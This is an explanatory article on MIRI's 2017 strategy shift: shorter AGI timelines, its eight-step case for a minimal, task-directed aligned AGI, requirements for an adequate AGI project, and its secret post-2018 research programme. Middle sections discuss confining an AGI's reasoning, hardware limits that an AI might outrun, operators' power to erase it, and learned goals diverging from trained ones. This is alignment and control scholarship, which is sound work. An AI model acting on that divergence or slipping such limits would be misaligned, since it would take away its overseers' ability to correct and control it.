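# MIRI's 2017 strategy: shorter AGI timelines and the goal of a minimal aligned AGI

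## What MIRI announced in April and December 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction. In 2017 its senior staff decided that human-level AI was more likely to arrive soon than they had thought, and they changed what the institute researched, whom it hired and how much it published. MIRI explained the new strategy in two blog posts. A strategy update of 30 April gave the revised forecasts and the plans for the year. A fundraising appeal of 1 December gave budgets and hiring goals for the next two years, and a chain of reasoning about how the arrival of human-level AI could go well.

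By its own account, MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky realized that someone would have to align such a system with human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013.

MIRI studies artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked which design principles would keep a system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators" as it became more intelligent and autonomous. Timelines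 are estimates of how long it will be until someone builds AGI. They matter to MIRI because alignment research has to finish first, and a programme that needs thirty years would finish too late if AGI is fifteen years away.

Going into 2017, MIRI had two research agendas. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) laid out the older one, which is mathematical, in late 2014. Textbook decision theory treats the decision-maker as standing outside the world. A real AI would be a physical part of the world it reasons about, too small to model all of it and too slow to work out every consequence of what it knows. Agent foundations is the attempt to describe how an ideal reasoner in that position would reason and decide. The newer agenda, which Jessica Taylor led, was based on the assumption that advanced AI would be qualitatively similar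 to present-day machine learning. In its August 2016 strategy update, MIRI (2016) planned to split its research time about evenly between the two agendas. The April 2017 post revises that plan.

### Who wrote the two posts

MIRI's blog lists the April post, *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), under Rob Bensinger, who managed the institute's research communications. According to a footnote, Nate Soares, then executive director, was responsible for the ideas. Soares had handed staff management and other administration to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, to free time for research. The blog lists the December post under Bourgon.

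The difference matters little, because bylines on the MIRI blog did not imply sole authorship. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), the named author admits to not having written every word, credits other staff with helping to develop the ideas, and adds that the blog's bylines had meant roughly this for a while. It is safer to read both posts as the institute's position, under a strategy that Soares set.

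The phrase "minimal aligned AGI" first appears in the December appeal, where MIRI (2017) made it one step in an eight-step picture of success. It means an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the period of acute danger. The nearest thing in the April post is a promise of future write-ups on "task-directed AGI" and on ways to limit the scope of an AGI's problem-solving. In October, Yudkowsky published the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", and MIRI's *October 2017 newsletter* (2017) featured it. Bourgon later pointed donors to that essay and to the April post for the institute's new views.

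### The case for shorter timelines

Bensinger gave four pieces of evidence in April and called the list far from exhaustive. AI research had become more visibly exciting and better funded, so more top talent in both the current and next generations would probably turn to it. AGI was getting more scholarly attention, and leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and FAIR (Facebook's AI laboratory) named it as their goal. Research groups associated with AGI were showing much clearer signs of profitability. All of this concerns people and money going into the field, which makes faster progress more likely but has little bearing on how hard the remaining problems are.

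The remaining item is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which went within a few months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals in standard play to dominating the best. (*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the period as a year.) MIRI thought AlphaGo showed that fairly general existing algorithms, given plenty of computing power, "run into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled" to a task so hard for people and so dependent on pattern recognition. Because it did not consider AlphaGo a large conceptual advance, MIRI lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs would be needed to get from current methods to human-level performance in other domains.

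The argument depends mostly on that last step, which gets only one sentence. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself as many times as its owners can afford. Most intellectual work has none of these features. AlphaGo was good evidence that existing techniques could do more than people had thought, but weaker evidence about how much further they would go outside games.

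MIRI's researchers had no consensus on timelines. In aggregate, they still assigned "medium-to-high probability" to the research community not having developed AGI by, for example, 2035. On average, though, research staff now gave moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI published no percentages, but a hypothetical rise from 25% to 40% would fit both statements, as would one from 35% to 50%. The April post reported a shift in the odds that MIRI thought large enough to act on, not a prediction that AGI would come by 2035.

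### What followed for strategy

MIRI drew two conclusions from its shorter timelines, the first being that the groups already working on AGI and its safety mattered more. If AGI is ten years away, the organisations that will build it probably exist already, which is less likely if it is forty years away. Short timelines therefore mean fewer important newcomers and more influence for existing groups, so relationships with those groups deserve more attention.

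The shorter timelines also had a consequence for research, because they change which lines of work can produce results in time. They also make it more likely that AGI will share features with present-day machine learning, presumably because the field has less time to invent something different and switch to it. The AlphaGo argument supports the same conclusion, since the first AGI is more likely to descend from current techniques if they scale further than expected.

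MIRI had already been moving in both directions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research proposal by researchers at Google and OpenAI, had brought the subject closer to the mainstream. MIRI had responded by cutting its broad outreach to the AI community and spending the time on closer collaboration with researchers it knew at the big laboratories. According to Bensinger, it moved faster and with more confidence in 2017.

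MIRI therefore planned to explore some new safety research directions, which it described as "very preliminary and exploratory", and to keep that work private at least through late 2017. It did not know whether the results might also help people build AGI, in which case publishing them could shorten timelines slightly and leave less time for alignment. Privacy would also spare researchers from weighing the safety trade-offs of every new result. MIRI intended to review the arrangement in the autumn, but it became a lasting policy.

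MIRI would also hire software engineers to prototype and test safety ideas related to machine learning, a change for a group made up mostly of mathematicians. Its advertisement, *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*, offered paid internships of two to three months. Recruits would start by replicating recent machine learning papers and move on to alignment ideas once they had shown they could do that.

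MIRI narrowed its outreach. It wanted to exchange background models (working assumptions about how AI would develop and what could go wrong) mainly with OpenAI and DeepMind, but also with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. It was already working on a joint research project with DeepMind.

### Soares's forecasts of research progress

Soares had promised in 2016 to publish predictions of MIRI's research progress early each year, and the April post contains the first set. The scale runs from 1 ("limited progress") through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"). Each score reflects the largest single result in an area, so ten modest results would still score a 3. The predictions, which Soares recorded on 21 March, cover only public work.

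The areas come from the agent foundations agenda. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims one has not had time to prove or refute, and naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. Vingean reflection concerns how an agent can justifiably trust a smarter successor. Error tolerance research aims to build systems that stay safe when their designers have made mistakes, and value specification research aims to give a system the right goals. The table lists Soares's forecasts alongside the scores MIRI later gave itself, the last of which appear in MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018).

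| Area | 2015: forecast / score | 2016: forecast / score | 2017: forecast / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 / no score |
| Value specification | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 / no score |

Progress in decision theory matched the forecast exactly three years running. For logical uncertainty, Soares expected a sharp drop after two strong years, with most of the probability on small advances and a low chance of a large insight, and MIRI did report a drop. He expected limited progress on Vingean reflection in both 2016 and 2017, but MIRI scored it at 4 both times. The 2017 score appears under a new heading, "robust delegation", because Scott Garrabrant had reorganised the agenda, and it is based largely on progress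 with the "tiling" problem of how an agent can approve successors that reason as it does. The later review also misquotes the 2016 forecasts, giving 3 for both logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. In August 2016 Soares described the progress he expected as "sizable" and "limited" respectively, which matches the 5 and the 1 in the April post.

MIRI graded its own work on a coarse scale, so the record is better evidence of what it expected of itself than of how much it achieved. It expected to make little public progress in 2017. Soares predicted that no area would do better than it had in 2016, citing both the hours going into each area and the difficulty of the problems.

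Soares forecast the lowest possible score for the bottom two rows, error tolerance and value specification, even though MIRI filed most of its machine learning agenda under them and the April post argued that AGI had become more likely to resemble machine learning. MIRI may have meant its private work to fill this gap. The public agenda did not fill it, because MIRI reduced its focus on that agenda during 2017 after finding it less obviously tractable than its other work.

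### Budgets, hiring and donations

In April MIRI planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017, with $2.25 million as its best guess, up from $1.75 million the year before. By December Bourgon expected the total to be only about $1.9 million, and attributed the difference to more researchers leaving than MIRI had budgeted for. MIRI ended up spending just under $2.1 million. According to the 2018 review, the largest deviation from the plan occurred because the researchers on the machine learning agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms.

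The December appeal nevertheless set out the fastest growth MIRI had yet attempted. MIRI wanted to add around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, and projected budgets of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019 if it found them. Its earlier goal had been to grow slowly to a budget of between $3 million and $4 million a year, with 13 to 17 researchers, and then stay at that level. Bourgon now expected to pass that level, and thought engineers would be easier to recruit than pure researchers who could work very independently. The internship advertisement had asked for people willing to accept a below-market rate, but by December MIRI was generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed, and it had shifted its search from interns to full-time staff.

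Bourgon set three fundraising targets, the lowest at $625,000 and the highest at $1.25 million. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that 358 donors gave $2,504,625, about twice the highest target. Cryptocurrency, whose price had soared in 2017, made up 66% of the money. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave about $764,000, more than the lowest target. MIRI had deliberately left surprise gifts of that kind out of its planning.

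In 2017 MIRI raised about $5.85 million, more than two and a half times its 2016 total and nearly three times what it spent. That included the first $1.25 million of a three-year, $3.75 million Open Philanthropy grant, listed in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the appeal (MIRI, 2017). Money was no longer the main constraint. Bourgon called the 2018 and 2019 budgets highly uncertain, mostly because MIRI could not tell how quickly it could hire research staff.

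## MIRI's case for a minimal aligned AGI

The last part of the December appeal, headed "Strategic background", explains how MIRI thought its work could lead to a good long-run future. MIRI started with that outcome and asked how it was most likely to come about. It then asked the same question about each answer, which produced a chain of eight steps ending in research choices people could make today.

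MIRI considers this the most likely route to success if success happens, but doesn't estimate how likely success is. Suppose, for illustration, that things go well in 10% of possible futures and that 60% of those good futures follow MIRI's route. It would then be the most common route to a good outcome, but only 6% of all possible futures would go well that way. MIRI gave no figure for either probability. In a footnote, it adds that less likely paths also deserve some of the world's resources, but it doesn't name any.

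### From a good future back to AGI

Step 1 is the good outcome, in which humanity works out the best possible long-run future for all sentient beings and brings it about. MIRI thought that people could say very little with confidence about that future, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of it would probably get both the goal and the implementation wrong. Humanity therefore needs step 2, a stable period in which decision-makers can improve their judgment and researchers can solve alignment for fully autonomous AI.

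That period cannot begin while the next AGI project might destroy the world. Step 3 is ending the acute risk period, when newly possible AGI could cause an existential catastrophe and nothing yet prevents it. MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under such time pressure to be catastrophic, so removing the danger has to come before deciding what to do with the future.

Step 4 is a technology that removes the danger. MIRI wrote that there were several plausible candidates but did not name them. Bensinger later gave examples of what an AGI might build for this purpose, including a nanofactory, better computing hardware, and a machine that scans human brains so that computers can run copies of them. He gave these examples in the comments on *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017 and MIRI staff published in 2022. Yudkowsky calls the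 decisive use of such a technology a pivotal act, an idea with many critics.

MIRI presented the first four steps as necessary for a good outcome. For step 5, it claimed only that AGI is the most likely way to get the technology soon enough, because it expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job. Shorter timelines strengthen this claim, since they leave less time for brain emulation or enhanced human intelligence to arrive first. MIRI did not try to predict who would build AGI, and allowed for anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration. It assumed that an AGI safe enough to use at all could automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, and that these would be enough. A reader who thinks governments could hold AGI back by agreement would already disagree with step 4, which calls for a technology.

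### Task-directed AGI

The systems in step 5 are task-directed. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky set out much of MIRI's vocabulary, defines the term as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. Painting one car pink is such a task, but painting as many as possible is not, because more effort always achieves more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a task-directed AGI a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own judgment.

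A genie might be easier to make safe for several reasons. It can ask its operators what they meant. It needs only as much power as the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its developers also have less to specify. Describing "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than describing everything people value. Arbital describes the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is moral hazard, because a genie's operators hold great power for as long as they use it, while a sovereign's makers face the temptation mainly during development.

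Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that this added much safety. He argued that a genie's only advantage over a system that predicts its users' orders and acts on the predictions is that it cannot mispredict people, and that most mispredictions would be harmless. A system needs no subtle grasp of human values to predict that users will not order their own deaths. He added that a genie needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was assuming the hard part was solved, since a design that could kill people only through a mistaken prediction would already solve alignment in principle, and Christiano had not yet presented one. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign was much harder to build, but allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in problems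 common to both.

Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in the 2022 comments on Yudkowsky's document. Kosoy argued that a given agent's goals may have a fairly short mathematical description, while "without undesirable side effects" depends on many details of what people find undesirable. An AI that works out what humans want and pursues it might then be easier to specify than one that safely performs a single task. Yudkowsky answered that developers would have to infer human preferences from data gathered at safe levels of intelligence, then rely on them in situations far outside that data. Bensinger conceded that a task-directed AGI is not necessarily easier in every respect, but argued that nobody could have the more ambitious system running within a few months or years of the first AGI. His argument assumes that developers would have only that long, but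 it holds even if Kosoy is right about which AI is easier to specify.

MIRI had favoured task-directed AGI for some time before December 2017. Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in sponsoring work on task-directed AGI. In a comment on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Eli Tyre recalled that MIRI deliberately switched from trying to design a sovereign to trying to design a minimal AI for science and engineering that would stabilise the world, so that people could solve the full problem later. Tyre placed the switch around 2016 but was unsure of the date.

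### The argument for minimality

Step 6 is the minimal aligned AGI. MIRI expected alignment to be very hard, and expected each additional capability to make it substantially harder. It therefore thought developers would be much more likely to succeed if they built only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.

Six weeks earlier, Yudkowsky (2017) had stated the general rule in *Minimality principle*. The first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. Danger here means how dangerous the AGI's *thinking* has to be, not how risky its physical actions look. A plan that involves alarming machinery but only requires the AGI to reason about chemistry might therefore be more minimal than a peaceful-looking plan that requires it to model and persuade politicians. The rule also applies to the AGI's internal operations.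 If searching every field of knowledge for a strategy is dangerous but sometimes necessary, the AGI should do it rarely and with the programmers' permission, and the programmers should check the results.

As an illustration, suppose that each capability has a 90% chance of being aligned, independently of the others (the figure is invented, not MIRI's). Cutting the number of capabilities from ten to five then raises the chance that all of them are aligned from 35% (0.9^10) to 59% (0.9^5).

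Independence is a doubtful assumption, however. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that an AGI's abilities to think about cars and planes would come from the same general architecture, not from separate handmade modules. The design of that architecture could therefore make both abilities safe or both unsafe. The table compares the independent case with three alternatives, again with invented numbers.

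| Assumption | Five capabilities all aligned | Ten capabilities all aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 90% chance | 59% | 35% |
| All succeed or fail together, with a 90% chance | 90% | 90% |
| An 80% chance that developers understand the system well (99% per capability), otherwise 54% per capability | 77% | 72% |
| Independent 90% chances, plus a 1% risk of failure from each pair of capabilities | 53% | 22% |

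If everything depends on one common cause, shortening the list of capabilities doesn't help. In the third row, which still averages 90% per capability, it adds about five percentage points. The developers' understanding matters far more there, since when it is poor, all five capabilities on the shorter list come out aligned only about 5% of the time. Shortening the list helps more in the last row, because ten capabilities form 45 pairs and five form only ten. MIRI's argument therefore works only if a substantial share of the risk comes from individual capabilities or their interactions. That seems plausible, but MIRI asserted it without demonstrating it.

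Even a minimal AGI would be formidable by any ordinary standard, because it would still have to end the acute risk period. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* discusses a remark from Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" that nobody has named an act weak enough for the AGI to be passively safe, yet powerful enough to stop other AGIs from destroying the world a year later.

Bensinger sketched a minimal aligned AGI in the comments on Yudkowsky's document. It would do vast amounts of reasoning at the level of a junior Google engineer, with rare, short bursts at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. It would think only about the inside of a small cube of space, and its goal would be to build one particular machine there. Another commenter objected that a system that ignores everything outside its cube could still release as much waste heat as a bomb. Bensinger agreed that this would be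 frightening if the system were as smart as physically possible, but thought that with a weaker system, people could watch for side effects it had not designed to go unnoticed. He admitted that nobody knew how to confine an AI's thoughts this way.

### Two misreadings and a disagreement about weak hardware

Bensinger (2018) reports in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that at least four readers misunderstood the December text. At least two thought the eight steps were MIRI's own plan. Bensinger explained that the steps describe what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen" if things went well, and that MIRI was trying to help future developers choose better designs, not to develop AGI. The misreading was understandable. Wei Dai remembers MIRI's plan in about 2013 as being to build a world-altering Friendly AI, though commenters on the post dispute how central that plan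 was.

MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also keep its capabilities to the minimum. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than anyone intended. Some readers misread "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned", as if developers could skimp on safety work provided the system stayed weak.

One commenter asked about an intermediate case, in which developers work hard on safety but leave one problem unsolved that they expect to appear only above a certain scale. Could they run the system well below that scale? The reply was that a project that had to rely heavily on this approach for its first AGI would probably be in a very bad position. A promising design would not search for solutions to problems its developers did not want solved, and it would be worrying if a design did search for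 them and failed only because it lacked the hardware.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* makes the same distinction more generally. A *limited* AI connected to the internet does nothing with the connection, because its programmers have not yet approved that domain. An AI that its makers merely *oppose* would use the connection if it could, so they rely on a physical barrier to stop it. Weak hardware is such a barrier. It may be worth having as a last resort, but it fails as soon as the developers underestimate what the AI can do on that hardware.

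Another comment questioned whether intelligence comes in small amounts at all. The commenter found it hard to imagine a "minimal arithmetician", because someone who understands arithmetic can build a perfect adding machine, while someone who doesn't will build a hopeless one. If general intelligence also rests on one simple algorithm, the first AGI might have it in full. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave some reason to doubt this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). Bigger or faster brains seem to get better at many things, which suggests that general intelligence comes in degrees. The arithmetic example also leaves room for limits, since a calculator with an eight-digit display adds perfectly, but only over a restricted range. Still, the comment is a fair warning that developers may not be able to choose how intelligent the first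 AGI is.

Issa Rice, another reader, asked whether MIRI now wanted three stages, in which a minimal aligned AGI would build a task-directed AGI, which would then help build a sovereign. Bensinger's later summary of steps 3 to 6, under Yudkowsky's document, implies only two stages, in which people first use a limited, task-directed AGI to keep humanity from destroying itself and then attempt the full problem. "Task-directed" describes the kind of goal the first system has, and "minimal" describes how much it can do.

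### What makes a project operationally adequate

In step 7a, an "operationally adequate" project has a technological lead in AGI. (MIRI (2017) used "strategically adequate" in the Effective Altruism Forum copy.) The December text lists seven requirements for such a project in one sentence. *Six Dimensions* gives a fuller account, and began as an informal answer to an AI researcher who asked what a good project would look like. In it, Yudkowsky combined two of the seven requirements, security mindset and priority for alignment, into one dimension, and graded each dimension from "token" upwards.

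| Dimension | What Yudkowsky counted as adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands the danger, and the board lets technical leaders stand ready to erase the AI |
| Research closure | Everyone on the project accepts secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it |
| Operational security | Major governments cannot quietly steal the code without unusual effort, and the code runs on machines cut off from outside networks |
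| Commitment to the common good | Leaders aim at a good long-run future for everyone, and put not harming humanity ahead of their own bright ideas |
| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited influence, and the project aims for the minimal AGI |
| Resources | The project can get things done two years ahead of anyone else |

The demands for secrecy and a long lead follow from Yudkowsky's expectation that, for at least a year, the leading project would have an AGI it could not yet align well enough for even a minimal act. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, increase the AGI's power and destroy the world. Leaked ideas would be nearly as bad, since he guessed that a rival could use them to build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour. Partnerships do not solve the problem, because a partnership is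 only as secure as its less secure member.

The operators need good intentions because the AGI would be limited. Yudkowsky expected the first task-directed AGI to be far weaker than a true superintelligence and unable to defend anyone against one. Its operators would therefore have to watch every other AGI project and keep a veto over what people did with the technology. If they had bad values, they could permanently block the good future of step 1.

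MIRI believed in December 2017 that no existing project met all the conditions. Yudkowsky named DeepMind as the obvious candidate on resources, but thought that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had made real progress on alignment mindset. He wrote that a new project could reach an adequate alignment mindset only by trusting him or Soares, or possibly Christiano, and that he had no instructions that would work without such a person. This makes the standard hard to apply. An outside inspector can check whether a server room has guards, but a laboratory that wanted an adequate alignment mindset could find out whether it had one only by asking the people who wrote the standard.

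### Understanding the system, and choosing the design early

A lead only gives the project time, which under step 7b it has to use to understand how its AGI breaks problems down, which parts work on which problems, and how the parts interact. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose engineers can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. AGI developers would have to state and check every basic assumption behind their account, and reject any change to the system that made such an account impossible.

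Keeping an AGI minimal also depends on this understanding, because developers can keep it from thinking about a subject only if they can tell which of its parts do that thinking. According to Arbital's more general discussion of limiting an AGI, designers need a good picture of the underlying processes to know which abilities they can separate.

Step 8 is to steer research early towards designs that people can understand and align. MIRI expected that aligning most approaches to AGI after the fact would require "long, multi-year delays". The adequate project Yudkowsky describes has a lead of about two years, and it would probably lose that lead if it discovered late that its design was opaque and had to fix it.

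MIRI aimed its research at this step, hoping to help developers recognise suitable designs. Shorter timelines made the step more urgent and harder, because they left less time to steer the field away from present-day machine learning methods if those methods proved hard to align.

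## The private research programme, its critics and its failure

For a year and a half after the April 2017 post, MIRI gave few details of the research it had begun. In November 2018, Soares (2018) outlined the work and said the technical details would stay private for some time. He listed three lines of research, which had grown out of separate ideas from Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and himself. Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, had started a precursor to the work around 2015.

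The most ambitious line of research was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which nearly all modern AI systems learn. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent measures how wrong the network's answers are, calculates which small change to each number would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats. For a single number w, each step replaces w with w − η × (slope of the error at w), where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the error is (w − 3)², w starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The slope is −6, so the first step moves w to 0.6. The second moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero. Training a large network does the same with billions of numbers at once. The trained network often works very well, but nobody chose its numbers for a reason, so it is hard to say how it reaches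 its answers.

Soares wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that people could understand and align from the start. These had to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but not as fast or convenient, and he did not expect them to produce a cat-picture classifier anytime soon. This research was MIRI's own attempt at step 8 of its picture of success, finding a design that developers could align. However, a method much slower than gradient descent would help only a project with a long lead over its rivals.

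In the second line of work, MIRI looked for parts of cognition that could be transparent by design. Programmers can read older, symbolic AI because they write its rules by hand, but much of what a mind does is hard to write down as rules. MIRI hoped to keep this readability without going back to handwritten rules. The third line was experiments on specific alignment problems that were deeper than any yet put into a computer environment. Soares did not name the problems.

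MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language in which functions behave like mathematical functions and the computer checks that the pieces of a program fit together before running it. These features suit people who want to reason about a program from its abstract structure. In late 2018 MIRI (2018) announced that Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, had joined the team. Kmett's own goal was a language that runs efficiently and allows strong formal guarantees about what a program will do.

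The new research did not break with agent foundations. Soares thought that anyone unexcited by logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, would probably not like the new work either. He had no interest in making current systems more robust, because he expected an AGI built on similar principles to be too opaque to align even after major progress in robustness. He had high hopes for the new directions, which some MIRI researchers thought might eventually lead to ways of tackling every basic alignment problem, by which he meant the problems of getting an AGI to perform limited tasks safely.

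### Deconfusion

MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which Soares defines roughly as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity. At ten he could not make sense of how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked hard to develop. Such confusion can take generations to clear up, but others can then learn the result quickly.

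Soares thought alignment was still at its equivalent of 1700. AlphaGo reasons only about a Go board, so nobody needs to worry that it will take over the world, however much computing power it has. Some of the danger seems to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the real world, despite getting much of it wrong, while a chess program is not. Bensinger's later sketch of an AGI that thinks only about the inside of a small cube depends on explaining this difference, because developers cannot limit what a system reasons about if they cannot describe the limit.

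Developers do not need clear concepts to build AGI, and this worried Soares most. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. It selected for passing on genes, yet humans enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Soares feared that gradient descent would similarly produce a capable system whose internal goals differ from the ones its developers trained it towards.

Until then, deconfusion had been work for philosophers and mathematicians. MIRI had known how to speed up its research only by adding what Soares called a relatively atypical breed of mathematician, who also had to share the institute's taste in problems very closely. The new directions involved building software to test intuitions, and tools for running such tests in quick succession. An engineer could take on part of this work and get a definite result, because the code would either pass its checks or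 fail. MIRI therefore began looking for people who were about as good as a top Google programmer, and did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

The code could not show whether the ideas behind it had anything to do with alignment. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people would have to judge the programme mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom he quotes, wrote that without the concept of deconfusion the institute's efforts would look "mostly inane". The concept makes those efforts at least coherent, but people can wrongly believe that they have stopped being confused, and researchers whose programme produces few outside tests will be slow to notice the mistake.

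### Why MIRI kept the work private

MIRI had kept the new research to itself since 2017, and in 2018 it made "nondisclosed-by-default" the rule for most of its results. These would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares said that he was describing his own thinking and did not expect it to persuade every rational person.

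One of his reasons was MIRI's worry from 2017 that its results might also help people build AGI, and he used two analogies to explain when they would. One was interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, which causes small errors in their calculations. Interval arithmetic keeps track of those errors by using a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, the square root of a number between 2 and 3 lies between 1.414 and 1.733. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like that, it should spread them as widely as possible.

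Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot itself classify a picture of a cat and an engineer can build a program that does so while hardly thinking about probability. A similar insight, published for the sake of safety, might turn out years later to have brought AGI closer. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which insights would do this, and concluded that MIRI should delay publication, perhaps for a long time.

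This argument gets weaker as timelines get shorter, which is a problem for a policy that began alongside MIRI's announcement of shorter timelines. If deep learning is already about to produce AGI, a new theory has little time to influence how anyone builds it. Soares raised this objection himself and answered that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that he would not commit to a course that was safe only if AGI came soon. His answer seems fair, given how moderate the 2017 shift was.

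He also believed that secrecy improved research. Many people at MIRI, including him, had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. When MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that no ideas would leave without a long process, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Their impressions may well be accurate, but they describe how the sessions felt, and freer sessions do not always produce better ideas.

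The remaining argument was that outsiders would lose little. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood why it had written them. He compared the current work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages exploring electromagnetism by intuition. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced those pages to a few equations. Writing up half-formed ideas would also take time away from developing them.

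There is some tension between calling the results too rough to help anyone and calling them potentially dangerous. The claims can both be true if other people might develop a rough idea into something dangerous over a decade. But the rougher the idea, the more the case for secrecy has to rest on saving time and thinking more freely rather than on the risk of speeding up AGI.

### The costs, and what critics made of them

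Soares listed five drawbacks of keeping research private. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would give less help to alignment researchers elsewhere, and get less feedback from them. Donors would have less information by which to judge its work. Secrecy would also take effort and strain relations with other people. Soares planned to work hard on the recruiting problem, was not very worried about slowing down other groups, and expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to publish, the less time others would have to build on its results, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering them.

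Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) describes MIRI's announcement as the most extreme response yet to worries about publishing dangerous AI research, in a field where people routinely post their papers online before review. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought it useful for one organisation to take the step, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. In its charter, OpenAI had already predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

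Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had led its machine learning agenda, gave a less favourable account. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) recalled that many researchers had secret projects about which Taylor learned almost nothing. Researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

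If MIRI kept that rule for long, it undercut one of the benefits Soares claimed in 2018. He wrote that the policy let researchers share an insight with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only before releasing it more widely. Researchers who are not allowed to ask about each other's work can share far fewer insights this way. But Taylor left before MIRI announced the 2018 policy, and the institute may have relaxed the rule by then. Replying to Taylor's post, Soares said he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting events as remembered but had misconstrued some of their conversations. His example concerned a plan for using AGI, and he did not dispute the account of the secrecy rules.

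Such rules are common in classified government work, where employees discuss a project only with colleagues who need to know about it. But a military contractor's customer is cleared to inspect the product, while MIRI's donors mostly had to trust what it told them.

Taylor also doubted that the private research was as good as the earlier public research, but allowed that disillusionment might have exaggerated the contrast. This is weak evidence about quality, because Taylor learned almost nothing about the secret projects and was in a poor position to judge them. A drop in good publications after 2017 doesn't settle the question either, since the secrecy policy would have caused one whether the research was going well or badly.

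Donors faced the same difficulty. Insisting on seeing results before giving would put pressure on MIRI to publish things it believed were dangerous, but giving without seeing them would reward a claim that any organisation could make, including one that had found nothing. A large funder could in principle send someone it trusted to look at the private work and report back, but a person giving a few hundred dollars could not.

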